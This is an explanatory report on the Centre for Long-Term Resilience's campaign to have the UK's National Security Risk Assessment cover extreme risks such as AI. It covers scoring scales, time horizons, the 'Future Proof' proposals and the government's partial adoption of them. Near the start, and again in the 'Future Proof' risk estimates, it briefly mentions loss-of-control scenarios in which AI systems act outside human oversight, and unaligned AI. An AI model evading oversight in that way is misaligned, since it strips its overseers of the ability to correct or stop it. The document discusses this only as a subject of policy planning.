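# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's campaign to put AI and extreme risks into UK risk planning

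## How the UK assesses national risks, and why CLTR wanted change

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, its name for high-impact global threats such as engineered pandemics or major accidents with advanced AI. Since 2021 it has pressed the UK government to assess these risks over a longer period, to check how well existing safeguards would cope with them, and to make one senior official accountable for risk across government. It also wants ministers to prepare for catastrophic risks from AI.

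As of late 2026, the campaign has got part of what it wanted. Officials now look five years ahead instead of two when they assess accidents and natural hazards, and the government publishes an analysis of long-term risks that covers AI. But the public register still has no emergency scenario specifically for AI. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next edition would include loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human oversight and that nobody can readily bring back under it. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October the Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), announced early work on how to respond to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

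### How a risk gets into the assessment

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK. Departments and local emergency planners work from it, but businesses, charities and outside experts have to rely on its public version, the National Risk Register (NRR).

The UK assigns each risk to a lead government department, a model the Cabinet Office describes in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject identifies its serious risks and makes sure that plans for response and recovery exist. The health department, for example, is responsible for pandemics. This gives the work to people who know the field and hold the relevant powers. But the same department writes the scenario, scores it and prepares for it, which does little to encourage pessimistic assessments.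 A risk that cuts across many departments, as AI does, may also have no natural lead.

Guidance from an older, undated round of the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, sets out the criteria a risk then had to meet. It had to count as a civil emergency in law or pose some other serious threat to national security. It also had to have a credible possibility of happening within two years, which generally meant a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. (The guidance also gives this figure as 0.00001%, which is 100 times too small.) For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. The harm had to be large enough to challenge central government, and the scenario had to add something to those already on the list. A cross-government steering group discussed each new proposal,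 and risks that fell short went into an "under review" category.

Most of the dangers that worry CLTR would probably meet the low threshold of one in 100,000 if anyone could estimate their likelihood. The two-year window and the demand for evidence were harder to satisfy. Officials could also set a risk aside because they knew too little to assess it, which tends to exclude a new technology until it has already done some harm.

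Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk and leaves out highly unlikely variants. Under the older guidance, the scenario was meant to be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by intelligence, data or historical precedent. A common rule is intended to make risks comparable, since otherwise one department might submit its best case and another its worst. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario has up to half the population falling ill, and the river flood scenario lasts two weeks in a large urban area. Departments plan for these scenarios, so how the owner writes one shapes what they prepare for.

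### Scores and bands

The owner then gives the scenario two scores from 1 to 5. One is likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set time horizon. The horizon is five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, on the reasoning that malicious threats change faster. Analysts use data and modelling to assess the likelihood of non-malicious risks. For malicious risks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result to a percentage so that both kinds of risk fit on one chart.

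Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into a single figure. The bands below are from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, and the 2026 guide has the same likelihood bands. The likelihood and impact scores are independent, so a risk can score 1 for one and 5 for the other.

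| Score | Likelihood within the time horizon | Impact: deaths | Impact: casualties | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

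The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one before, and the top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the NSRA are fairly unlikely.

These scales suit floods and train crashes, but they distinguish poorly between extreme risks. The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no ceiling, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would both score 5. On the 2026 matrix, a failure of the water supply shares a cell with a pandemic. The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom. A 0.2% chance over five years is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, and a risk at that level scores 1, as does one forty times less likely, at the old entry threshold. This may not matter to a planner deciding how many generators to store, but the scales give very little help to someone deciding how much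 a country should spend on preventing its worst possible disasters. The scoring also concentrates on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad, so it takes little account of the global reach that defines an extreme risk.

### Challenge, the matrix and the public version

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then look for uncertainty in the evidence and inconsistency in the scores. According to the Cabinet Office, an independent chair now leads each panel. Officials also give each risk, malicious or not, a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. The experts can question and help refine the scores, but the government's descriptions of the process give them no veto, and the department still owns its score.

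The final scores go on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact. Under the older guidance, a risk in the red zone was likely to need its own plan, while planners could cover lesser risks through generic preparations for common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. The guidance also had departments list linked and compound risks, such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage, but nobody scored the combinations. This gap is a problem for anyone worried about global catastrophes, which would presumably cause many failures at once.

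The government groups some of the most sensitive risks in the public register and plots only the average of each group, so readers can't always tell how officials scored a particular attack. Officials used to reassess the risks in the NSRA in periodic rounds, but since the 2025 edition they have done so on a rolling basis. The latest register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

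### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events, such as a flood or an attack, that may need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, are long-term challenges that wear down security, the economy or society.

This division is fairly recent. Under the older guidance, departments entered chronic risks such as modern slavery in the NSRA alongside other risks, using a scenario in which the problem grew over a given period. The government later removed chronic risks, which last appeared in the 2020 register. It had reasonable grounds for doing so, since it makes little sense to ask how likely a problem is when it is already happening, and the remedy is usually a change of policy rather than an emergency response. The government now assesses these risks through a separate process, and in July 2025 it published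 the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes.

Some risks are both chronic and acute. Antibiotic resistance is chronic, but it would make a sudden pandemic deadlier. In the 2025 register, the UK government acknowledged that advances in AI had implications for both kinds of risk. Owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks make them worse. How officials classify AI still matters in practice, because a chronic risk gets no place on the matrix and no reasonable worst-case scenario in the NSRA for departments to plan against.

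### What Covid-19 exposed

Before 2020, the UK's system for assessing national risks was well regarded. A speaker in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) called this "the great irony", given what followed. In the risk register in force when the pandemic arrived, the government had written that emerging infectious diseases might cause "up to 100 fatalities", but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

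Officials had long ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but until 2023 the pandemic scenario in the register was based on an illness like influenza. A new coronavirus fell under a separate entry, which was for a small outbreak, so neither entry described a large coronavirus outbreak.

The government's explanation in the 2025 register is that any disease that spreads through the air has much in common with influenza, so plans for the two would overlap considerably. That is partly right, but the shared description included the claim that such diseases allow "few easy immediate countermeasures". A country planning on that premise will probably prepare to treat the sick and bury the dead, and think less about testing, tracing and stopping the spread. The Cabinet Office now reports that its planning covers all five routes of transmission between people, and the register's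 methodology allows several scenarios for a single risk.

This gives CLTR strong evidence that one badly chosen scenario can mislead a whole planning system, however carefully officials score it. It is weaker evidence for a longer time horizon, because a pandemic was already on the list with a high score, and looking five years ahead instead of two would have changed little. The system lacked varied scenarios and a rigorous check of whether the plans would work.

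### CLTR and its partners

Two former officials, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, founded CLTR, which was originally called Alpenglow. Mercer, its chief executive, is a lawyer who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther, its director, had worked in seven government departments, most recently the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Development, according to the Centre's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

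The Centre for Long-Term Resilience started from the concern that daily politics distracts policymakers from long-term problems. It offers officials "extra hands" and tries to suggest specific, practical steps. It considers nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts to be extreme risks but does not currently work on either, focusing instead on AI and biology. Its stated influences include academic research on existential risk, risk management in private companies and some of the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good.

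According to Magaway (2023), CLTR had received over $2.8 million by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker with a strong interest in existential risk. This funding helps to explain which risks CLTR chose to work on, but it isn't an argument against CLTR's proposals, which borrow heavily from ordinary corporate practice.

Much of the research came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Mercer was a research affiliate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. CLTR's best-known academic ally was Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute who had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Ord and Mercer led the writing of *Future Proof* (2021), CLTR's first major report.

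In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Scoring that estimate on the government's scales helps show what concerned him and CLTR. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, which Ord did not believe, it would be less than 0.4% in any two years and about 0.9% in any five. Either figure would get a likelihood score of 2. The impact score would be 5, the same as for a long national power cut. Ord's estimate rests more on judgement than data and may be far too high, but even if it were right, the matrix would give roughly these scores.

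Ord also objected to leaving out the unlikely variants. In his *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to a House of Lords committee, he proposed special units inside departments, including one to make sure climate policy dealt with a roughly 5% chance of warming above six degrees. The proposal kept the lead department model and was meant to make each department consider the extreme versions of its own risks.

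The three institutions continued to work together. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), one author from each, argued in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* that the UK was well placed to lead the world in this field, partly because of the experts at the Oxford and Cambridge centres. They had an interest in making this argument, though few other countries had two such centres.

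### The opening in March 2021

In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review, a single plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy. In it, ministers promised to build resilience to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events as well as more familiar emergencies. They also promised a new national resilience strategy, and later invited outsiders to submit evidence for it.

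The timing was very good for CLTR. Ministers had acknowledged, in their own words, the kind of event that the NSRA's scales handled worst, so the think tank could present its proposals as a way to keep a promise the government had already made. The government had also yet to write the strategy that could include them, and the public had fresh memories of the harm poor preparation can do. *Future Proof* appeared in June, three months after the Review, so it cannot have prompted the Review's promise, and the government might have made some of the later reforms without it.

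## What "Future Proof" proposed in 2021

CLTR published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, ahead of a government spending review, and aimed it at people who set budgets. Most of its eleven authors came from the Oxford and Cambridge centres. *Future Proof* rated the government's attention to each subject, listed actions for the next twelve months and gave costs for many of them.

### The case for acting

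Ord and Mercer argue that extreme risks are rising. They say that humanity has been a greater danger to itself than nature is since the first atomic bomb, and that new technology keeps adding to the danger. In a working paper from the same year, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, Ord (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 6 from human ones. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

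"Future Proof" concentrates on AI and biology because, in its authors' view, policymakers already paid much more attention to climate change and nuclear security. These odds alone would also be reason enough. The authors used their own judgement to grade the government's focus green where it was already extensive, amber where it was limited and red where there was almost none. AI and risk management both got amber, biosecurity fell between amber and red, and research fell between green and amber. Nothing got a plain red, so their complaint is that the government was doing too little for the stakes, rather than nothing.

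Finally, Ord and Mercer argue that preparation is cheap. They say that Covid-19 cost the UK over £300 billion in 2020, and that tens of millions of pounds would pay for a great deal of progress on extreme risks. The £300 billion comes from forecasts of government borrowing. In March 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected a deficit of £55 billion for the coming financial year, and by November it expected £394 billion. The difference measures the damage to the public finances in one year, which is only part of what the pandemic cost.

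Whether the proposed budget would be well spent depends on how much it would reduce the chance of a large loss, not just on the size of that loss. Ord writes that better risk management has an expected value of millions of lives and billions of pounds, but he shows no calculation. Still, the risk management reforms in "Future Proof" would cost £8.26 million a year, and would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a £300 billion loss by about 1 in 36,000. It is easy to believe that a competent office could achieve a reduction that small.

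### AI in the report

"Future Proof" sorts the risks from AI into three groups. Misuse is when people use AI to cause harm deliberately, such as by disrupting politics with fake videos. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and the potential harm grows as companies build AI into vehicles and energy systems. Structural risks come from widespread use of AI changing society, for example by causing rapid unemployment or concentrating power in a few companies and states.

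Ord and Mercer say that even the AI of 2021 could lead or contribute to extreme risks. Their examples give this limited support, because a car crash or a fake video is far less serious than a global catastrophe. They only briefly discuss the scenario that clearly fits their definition, human-level AI that does not share human objectives. They report a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, but give no source. The figure was secondhand even in 2021, and it predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what experts expect now. AI has since advanced fast enough that 2040 no longer looks especially early.

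"Future Proof" praised the government's new AI bodies and its guidance on ethics. It rated the government's record amber because officials talked a good deal about bias, transparency and accountability but spent very little on the wider range of dangers that safety researchers worry about. Its main requests on AI, including some from the chapters on risk management and research, were as follows.

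| Request | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Track progress in AI and its effects on society | £600,000 |
| Bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | Not costed |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not costed |
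| Create a regulator for the safety of defence software | £5 million |
| Give researchers free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial uses | £35 million |
| Spend more on AI safety research | Not costed |

The computing fund would cost about 15 times as much as the first three items together. "Future Proof" proposed it because universities could no longer afford the computers behind the main advances, which left companies to set the direction of research. The request on weapons concerned a definition that counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No system then in development could meet that standard, which "Future Proof" described as close to human intelligence.

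In 2021 CLTR mostly wanted the government to understand AI better and use it carefully. None of these requests was for an emergency plan for AI, and CLTR had not yet asked what the country would do if an AI system got out of control. "Future Proof" also proposed a dedicated "red team" to test plans by looking for their weaknesses, but the suggested exercises were a cyber attack, the loss of cloud computing, a long internet outage and the release of a virus.

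### Three criticisms of the NSRA

Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge, contributed the chapter on risk management. He credited the UK with identifying risks reasonably well by international standards, then listed three technical faults in the NSRA.

One problem was that the government's risk assessment tended to leave out future risks and low-probability risks. Ord includes extracts from a longer paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who add that officials paid too much attention to recent events. Ord's own example is volcanic ash. The government added it to the assessment in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was likely.

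Low probability and distance in time are separate problems, and on Ord's figures they affect different risks. He puts the chance that a supervolcano will cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 over a century, or about one in a million a year. That is below the entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 in the older government guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. His figure for AI works out at roughly 1 in 950 a year, far above the threshold. A probability threshold would therefore exclude the natural disasters that worry Ord least, while the bigger obstacle for AI is the short assessment period.

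Hilton also objected that the reasonable worst-case scenario was not clearly defined. He and Baylon argued that officials described risks according to what seemed reasonable to plan for, which could mislead anyone comparing the risks. A minister might read the scenario as an estimate of how bad things could get, when the official who wrote it had chosen something the department could handle.

Later official wording still has this problem. Under the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials still discount "highly unlikely variations", but no figure is given for "highly unlikely". The government's 2025 register uses the phrase for a chance of 5–25%, but it can hardly mean that in the methodology, since many of the scenarios on the matrix are less likely than 5%.

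The remaining criticism was that the NSRA lacked a robust vulnerability assessment, which would rate how well existing safeguards and response plans would cope. Likelihood and impact alone don't distinguish a danger the country is ready for from an equally serious one it has ignored. Hilton wanted assessors to look at the strength of the response plans, how far the threat came from outside and how quickly it would develop.

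Covid-19 supports this point better than the other two. The UK's influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, and no body had the job of checking whether departmental plans were adequate. Outside reviewers also missed the weakness. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, placed the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. A vulnerability assessment would need to test plans in detail, because a general rating like this can be badly wrong.

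### What a longer horizon would change

The following illustrative calculation, which comes from neither CLTR nor the government, shows how much the time horizon matters. If the risk is the same every year, Ord's 1-in-10 chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^(*n*/100) within *n* years. The scores below use the likelihood bands in the UK government's guide to the 2026 register.

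| Time horizon | Chance of catastrophe | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.21% | 2 |
| 5 years | 0.53% | 2 |
| 15 years | 1.6% | 3 |
| 25 years | 2.6% | 3 |

Extending the horizon from two years to five, as the government has since done for non-malicious risks, does not change the score. The horizon would have to be about ten years for a score of 3, and nearly fifty for a 4. A longer horizon would also make other risks more likely to occur within it. For example, a flood with a 5% chance of happening in five years has a 14% chance in fifteen. If each risk's annual probability stays constant, extending the horizon does not change the order in which the risks rank.

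Looking further ahead helps with risks that grow over time. Suppose that AI cannot cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, and that Ord's 1 in 10 chance is spread evenly over the ninety years after that. The chance would be zero over the next two or five years, but about 0.6% over fifteen and 1.7% over twenty-five. An official with a five-year horizon would have no reason to list the risk, even if preparing for it took a decade. This is a good argument for a longer horizon, although forecasts fifteen years ahead will be much less reliable than those two years ahead.

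Changing the time horizon does not fix the impact scale. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the UK, about 69 million people, the expected number of deaths over five years would be roughly 360,000. For an equally likely accident that killed 1,001 people, it would be about five. Both would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they would share a cell in the matrix. The extinction scenario might never reach the matrix, because its owner could discount it as a highly unlikely variation and score a milder one.

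### Three lines of defence

To correct these faults and prevent them from recurring, "Future Proof" proposed the "three lines of defence" model, borrowed from private companies, especially in finance. The model separates the people responsible for managing risks from those who oversee that work, and both from independent auditors. Ord worked out the details and the costs.

Departments would still own the risks, with help from eight new units of two to six civil servants each. Five would cover specific risks: AI, biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, and the electricity grid. The other three would handle research, international work and the government's management of extreme risks. The last of these would also press the Treasury to change the discount rate it uses to compare present costs with future benefits. At the standard 3.5% a year, a benefit thirty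 years away counts for about 36% of the same benefit today, so long-term prevention can look like poor value.

The AI unit, in the business department, would have three staff and cost £260,000 a year. The biological unit would have six and cost £514,000, although Ord considers AI three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. Presumably he expected the biological unit to have more to do right away.

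A Chief Risk Officer with a staff of ten would oversee the departments. They would run the vulnerability assessments, check that departments' plans were adequate and help improve them. The officer could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their response. Officials normally answer to ministers, so this would be a lot of authority for an official, and Ord therefore insisted that the officer have seniority, strong political support and a good deal of independence. In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the House of Lords, Ord gave the same job to a new Deputy National Security Adviser, who would also take over the NSRA. This version would fit more easily into the existing hierarchy.

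A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and with a staff of thirteen, would audit the whole system and advise the Chief Risk Officer. Ord and Mercer wanted it to answer to Parliament. It would have an endowment to protect it from spending cuts, and its experts would have security clearances so that they could see classified material. They cited Switzerland, where an independent institute offers a separate view of national risks. As a cheaper alternative, they suggested that the National Audit Office, which already audits public spending, take on the work, though it would lack the specialist knowledge.

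The design has a weakness in how the chief risk officer is supervised. Chief risk officers in companies get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of a board committee. To reproduce this, Ord had the government's officer report to the head of the civil service and to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the institute. The institute's head would then supervise the person whose work the institute audits, which blurs the separation that justifies having three lines. *Future Proof* also allows for a parliamentarian as chair, which would be the better choice.

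| Part of the proposal | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Eight departmental units | £2.08 million |
| Chief Risk Officer and office | £999,000 |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | £1.02 million |
| Structure in total, as Ord gives it | £4.12 million |
| Fund for the first changes | £4.14 million |
| Total | £8.26 million |

The £8.26 million fund for first changes includes versions of several requests that *Future Proof* also prices separately, so adding the two sets of figures would count some items twice. The fund allots £2.19 million to AI, £1.63 million to defence and cyber security and £318,000 to biosecurity. It excludes the most expensive ideas, such as the computing fund and new research programmes, so it would pay for people to manage extreme risks, but much of the actual preparation would cost extra.

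Ord told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about twenty people had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the plan easier to start, but it also meant that a fairly small community could have helped design, fund and staff the institutions meant to give government independent advice.

### Objections

Critics could object that the numbers are one philosopher's opinion. In his evidence to the Lords, Ord himself calls them "rough personal estimates" and warns that other experts will differ. He is less careful in the working paper, where he says he calculated the one-in-six figure and leaves out the warning. The best reply to the objection is in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a 2021 article by Ord and Dannreuther, which argues that the risk is too high to accept if the estimate is "even roughly right".

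That reply works for some of the proposals. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 1 in 10,000 a year, well above the old entry threshold. An accountable official and a check on departmental plans would be worth having even if the true figure were far lower, since they would also help with floods and ordinary pandemics. But whether AI deserves more money than, say, the electricity grid depends heavily on the estimates. At a tenth of Ord's figure, AI would get the lowest likelihood score whether assessed over two years or five.

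Ord and Mercer themselves raise another objection, that the new structure could become isolated from the rest of government. They answer that the problem is more a lack of accountability than of coordination, and that urgent business will keep pushing extreme risks aside until one person is responsible for them. The units would belong fully to their departments, and the oversight committee would bring the three lines together.

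This doesn't fully answer a related criticism from their own allies. In evidence from the Cambridge centre, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues called it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards, because a hazard's danger depends on the society it strikes. They recommended putting effort into systems where many risks meet, such as power and food supplies. The two approaches are compatible, since the group also supported policies on specific risks, and Jess Whittlestone, who contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, was one of the five who prepared this evidence. But five of Ord's eight units are organised by hazard. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the AI unit in the business department and the biological unit in the health department could each assume that the other was dealing with it.

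Critics could also say that the plan would take resources from more common emergencies. It would divert very little money, but the time of ministers and senior officials is scarcer. Ord's description of the Chief Risk Officer gives this objection some force, because he wants the officer to be responsible for every kind of risk but motivated mainly by extreme ones "rather than short-term emergencies". A department preparing for next winter's floods might reasonably worry about how much attention it would get.

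By February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer had trimmed the plan. Their joint paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, asked the government to extend the NSRA's horizon "well beyond two years", without naming a figure. It kept the Chief Risk Officer and the institute but replaced the list of eight units with a general statement that some departments would need extra support and expertise. It compared the officer to a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos. The government was by then writing its resilience strategy, and the paper noted that officials across Whitehall were already exploring the three lines of defence.

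## What the government adopted in the 2022 Resilience Framework

The government published its Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022. In it, ministers adopted several of CLTR's ideas about how to assess risks, usually in a weaker form, but very little of its plan for overseeing departments. Most of these ideas also had more powerful supporters, so CLTR's influence is hard to judge.

### The call for evidence

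On 13 July 2021, nearly six weeks after CLTR published *Future Proof*, the Cabinet Office asked the public for evidence for a new resilience strategy. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, the minister in charge, Penny Mordaunt (2021), said the government needed to follow the work of Ord's institute at Oxford. She wanted a better understanding of humanity's prospects "against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters at a scale not seen before".

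CLTR quoted this passage in later papers, and it shows that a minister knew of the research. But Mordaunt gave the subject only a few sentences and promised to study it, not to act on it. The potential catastrophes she listed, other than pandemics, were terrorist attacks, power failures, floods and space weather. She also said officials were already reviewing the NSRA's methodology with outside partners. Most of the later changes to the NSRA came from that review, and a report CLTR had published the month before probably had little influence on the review.

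The Cabinet Office's *Call for Evidence* (2021) was open for eleven weeks. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted their own response, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021), on the last day, so CLTR was not the only group raising extreme risks.

### The Lords committee

The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020. It heard from 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read a confidential version of the NSRA. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), concluded that the NSRA was biased against unlikely disasters and that nobody formally audited departments' plans.

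Its main remedy looks a lot like Ord's. The committee wanted a Government Chief Risk Officer to run a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience at arm's length from ministers. The Office would set standards, analyse how ready the country was and audit departments. Ord wanted a separate, independent institute to audit the whole system. The committee gave oversight and audit to one office, which would be simpler, but the office would audit departments against its own standards. Its expert council and a new parliamentary committee would have to provide the independent check.

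It is unclear how much the committee took from Ord, who sent in his plan before the Integrated Review came out in March 2021. The committee cites other people in its passages on governance, time horizons and auditing, and could easily have reached its recommendation without him. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, wanted an independent body with statutory powers because he thought a minister for resilience would never have the rank to win money from the Treasury. Sir David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, wanted someone with a high profile to scrutinise preparations.

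The committee's members were probably open to his argument, though. They included Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who also had links to it. The committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies and quoted Simon Beard, a researcher at the centre, on methods for thinking about the future. One of its thirty recommendations was about biological security, but none was specifically about AI.

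The committee came close to CLTR's position on time horizons. Roger Hargreaves ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that produced the NSRA. He defended the two-year period, arguing that longer forecasts are less certain. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee recommended a five-year period, plus a fifteen-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious ones.

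The committee disagreed with CLTR about how much to focus on particular dangers. It wanted officials to spend less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of power or communications. It would have kept special plans only for a short list of very serious risks. General preparations would help with many accidents involving AI, but much less with a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, because the only useful way to prepare for that is to prevent it.

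### The government's reply

In March 2022, the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted nine of the thirty recommendations outright, agreed "in principle" with eighteen, rejected two and put off one, on renaming the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Agreement in principle usually meant that ministers shared the aim but preferred to pursue it through work already under way.

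The government postponed a decision on the Chief Risk Officer and the new Office until after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 Inquiry. It warned that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks. This concern is reasonable, because a department that expects someone else to check its plans may take less care over them. But accountability was already weak. Hargreaves had told the House of Lords committee that his team's approach was "carrot rather than stick", and it had no power to make departments plan together.

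Ministers went further on the NSRA. They agreed to assess some risks over up to five years, to use several scenarios where one was not enough, and to handle chronic risks separately. They kept the two-year period for malicious risks, saying uncertainty beyond that was unacceptably high. They did not adopt the fifteen-year assessment, although the Government Office for Science was about to start a separate project on long-term trends.

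Uncertainty is a weak reason to reject the fifteen-year assessment. The committee wanted it in addition to the shorter one, so departments could have kept planning with the five-year scores. The new rule also suits AI poorly, since officials would assess an accident over five years but a deliberate attack using the same system over only two.

The committee had asked for a second matrix showing impact against vulnerability. Ministers promised to consider a "more focussed vulnerability approach" and to show more clearly in the next NSRA how officials already took vulnerability into account. They also agreed to a yearly debate in Parliament on the NSRA. The Lords debated the committee's own report in January 2023, after ministers had published the Framework.

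### What was in the Framework

After two changes of prime minister since Mordaunt's speech, the UK Government published the promised strategy as a "framework". It set out plans running to 2030, including a new Head of Resilience, who would guide good practice, encourage departments to meet standards and test their plans. Ministers promised that this official would not "duplicate or cut across" the responsibilities of departments or existing senior officials. Ord's proposed Chief Risk Officer would have cut across those responsibilities, because the role included the power to assign risks to ministers.

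Departments would therefore remain responsible for their own risks. Ministers admitted that this had worked badly for Covid-19, because treating a pandemic as a health emergency had led to little planning outside the health service. They promised to clarify who was responsible for the few risks that span departments, but called this "not a radical change".

The Cabinet Office already had a new Resilience Directorate. According to the UK Government (2023), officials had reorganised the department in September 2022 to separate preparation from crisis response. The COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers manage emergencies, remained responsible for crisis response.

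Ministers also promised an annual statement to Parliament on risks and the government's performance. They gave themselves until 2025 but said in a written answer, republished on Parallel Parliament, that they hoped to make the first one within a year. They did so on 4 December 2023, when Oliver Dowden's *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement* listed "malign AI use-cases" among the threats to the country. The statement gives Parliament a regular chance to ask questions, but it is a much weaker check than an audit because ministers report on their own performance.

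The requests in the table below come from Ord and Mercer, Ord's evidence to the Lords, and the 2022 joint paper *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. The last column shows how far ministers had committed to each request by December 2022, whether or not they later delivered it.

| CLTR and its allies' request | What ministers promised in the Framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the NSRA's horizon well beyond two years | Five years for some risks | Partly adopted |
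| Assess vulnerability to each risk | Better consideration of vulnerabilities, with no separate rating | Partly adopted |
| Improve how the NSRA categorises, compares and communicates risks | Several scenarios for some risks, separate treatment of chronic risks and a fuller public register | Partly adopted |
| Use more outside expertise in the NSRA | A larger role for external experts | Adopted |
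| Appoint a powerful Chief Risk Officer | A Head of Resilience with no authority over departments | Partly adopted |
| Adopt the three lines of defence | No such structure | Not adopted |
| Create an independent institute to audit the system | No such body | Not adopted |
| Set up extreme risk units in departments, including one for AI | Clearer ownership of complex and catastrophic risks | Not adopted |
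| Test plans with frequent exercises and a dedicated red team | A revived national exercise programme | Partly adopted |

Ministers were much more willing to change the risk assessment than to change who controlled it. One Cabinet Office team could revise the NSRA's methods if other departments agreed. The governance proposals would have cost little, but they were harder to accept because a Chief Risk Officer would have taken authority from those departments and an independent institute would have exposed ministers to regular public criticism.

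"Partly adopted" is a generous description of what happened to the Chief Risk Officer proposal. Ministers created a senior post covering a similar area, but without the powers that were the proposal's main point. The longer time horizon was a more substantial change because it applied to the risk scores themselves, but it still fell short of what CLTR thought extreme risks required.

AI was almost absent from the Framework's chapter on risk. The only mention of machine learning is as a tool that the National Situation Centre, which gathers data during emergencies, might use in future. Ministers discussed "rapid technological change" in general terms, and the chapter does not mention that Mordaunt had singled out AI when she launched the work.

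### CLTR's response

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* on 21 December, two days after the Framework came out. CLTR called the Framework "a welcome first step" and praised the new posts, the annual statement and the promise of clear ownership for catastrophic risks. It also listed six areas that needed more work.

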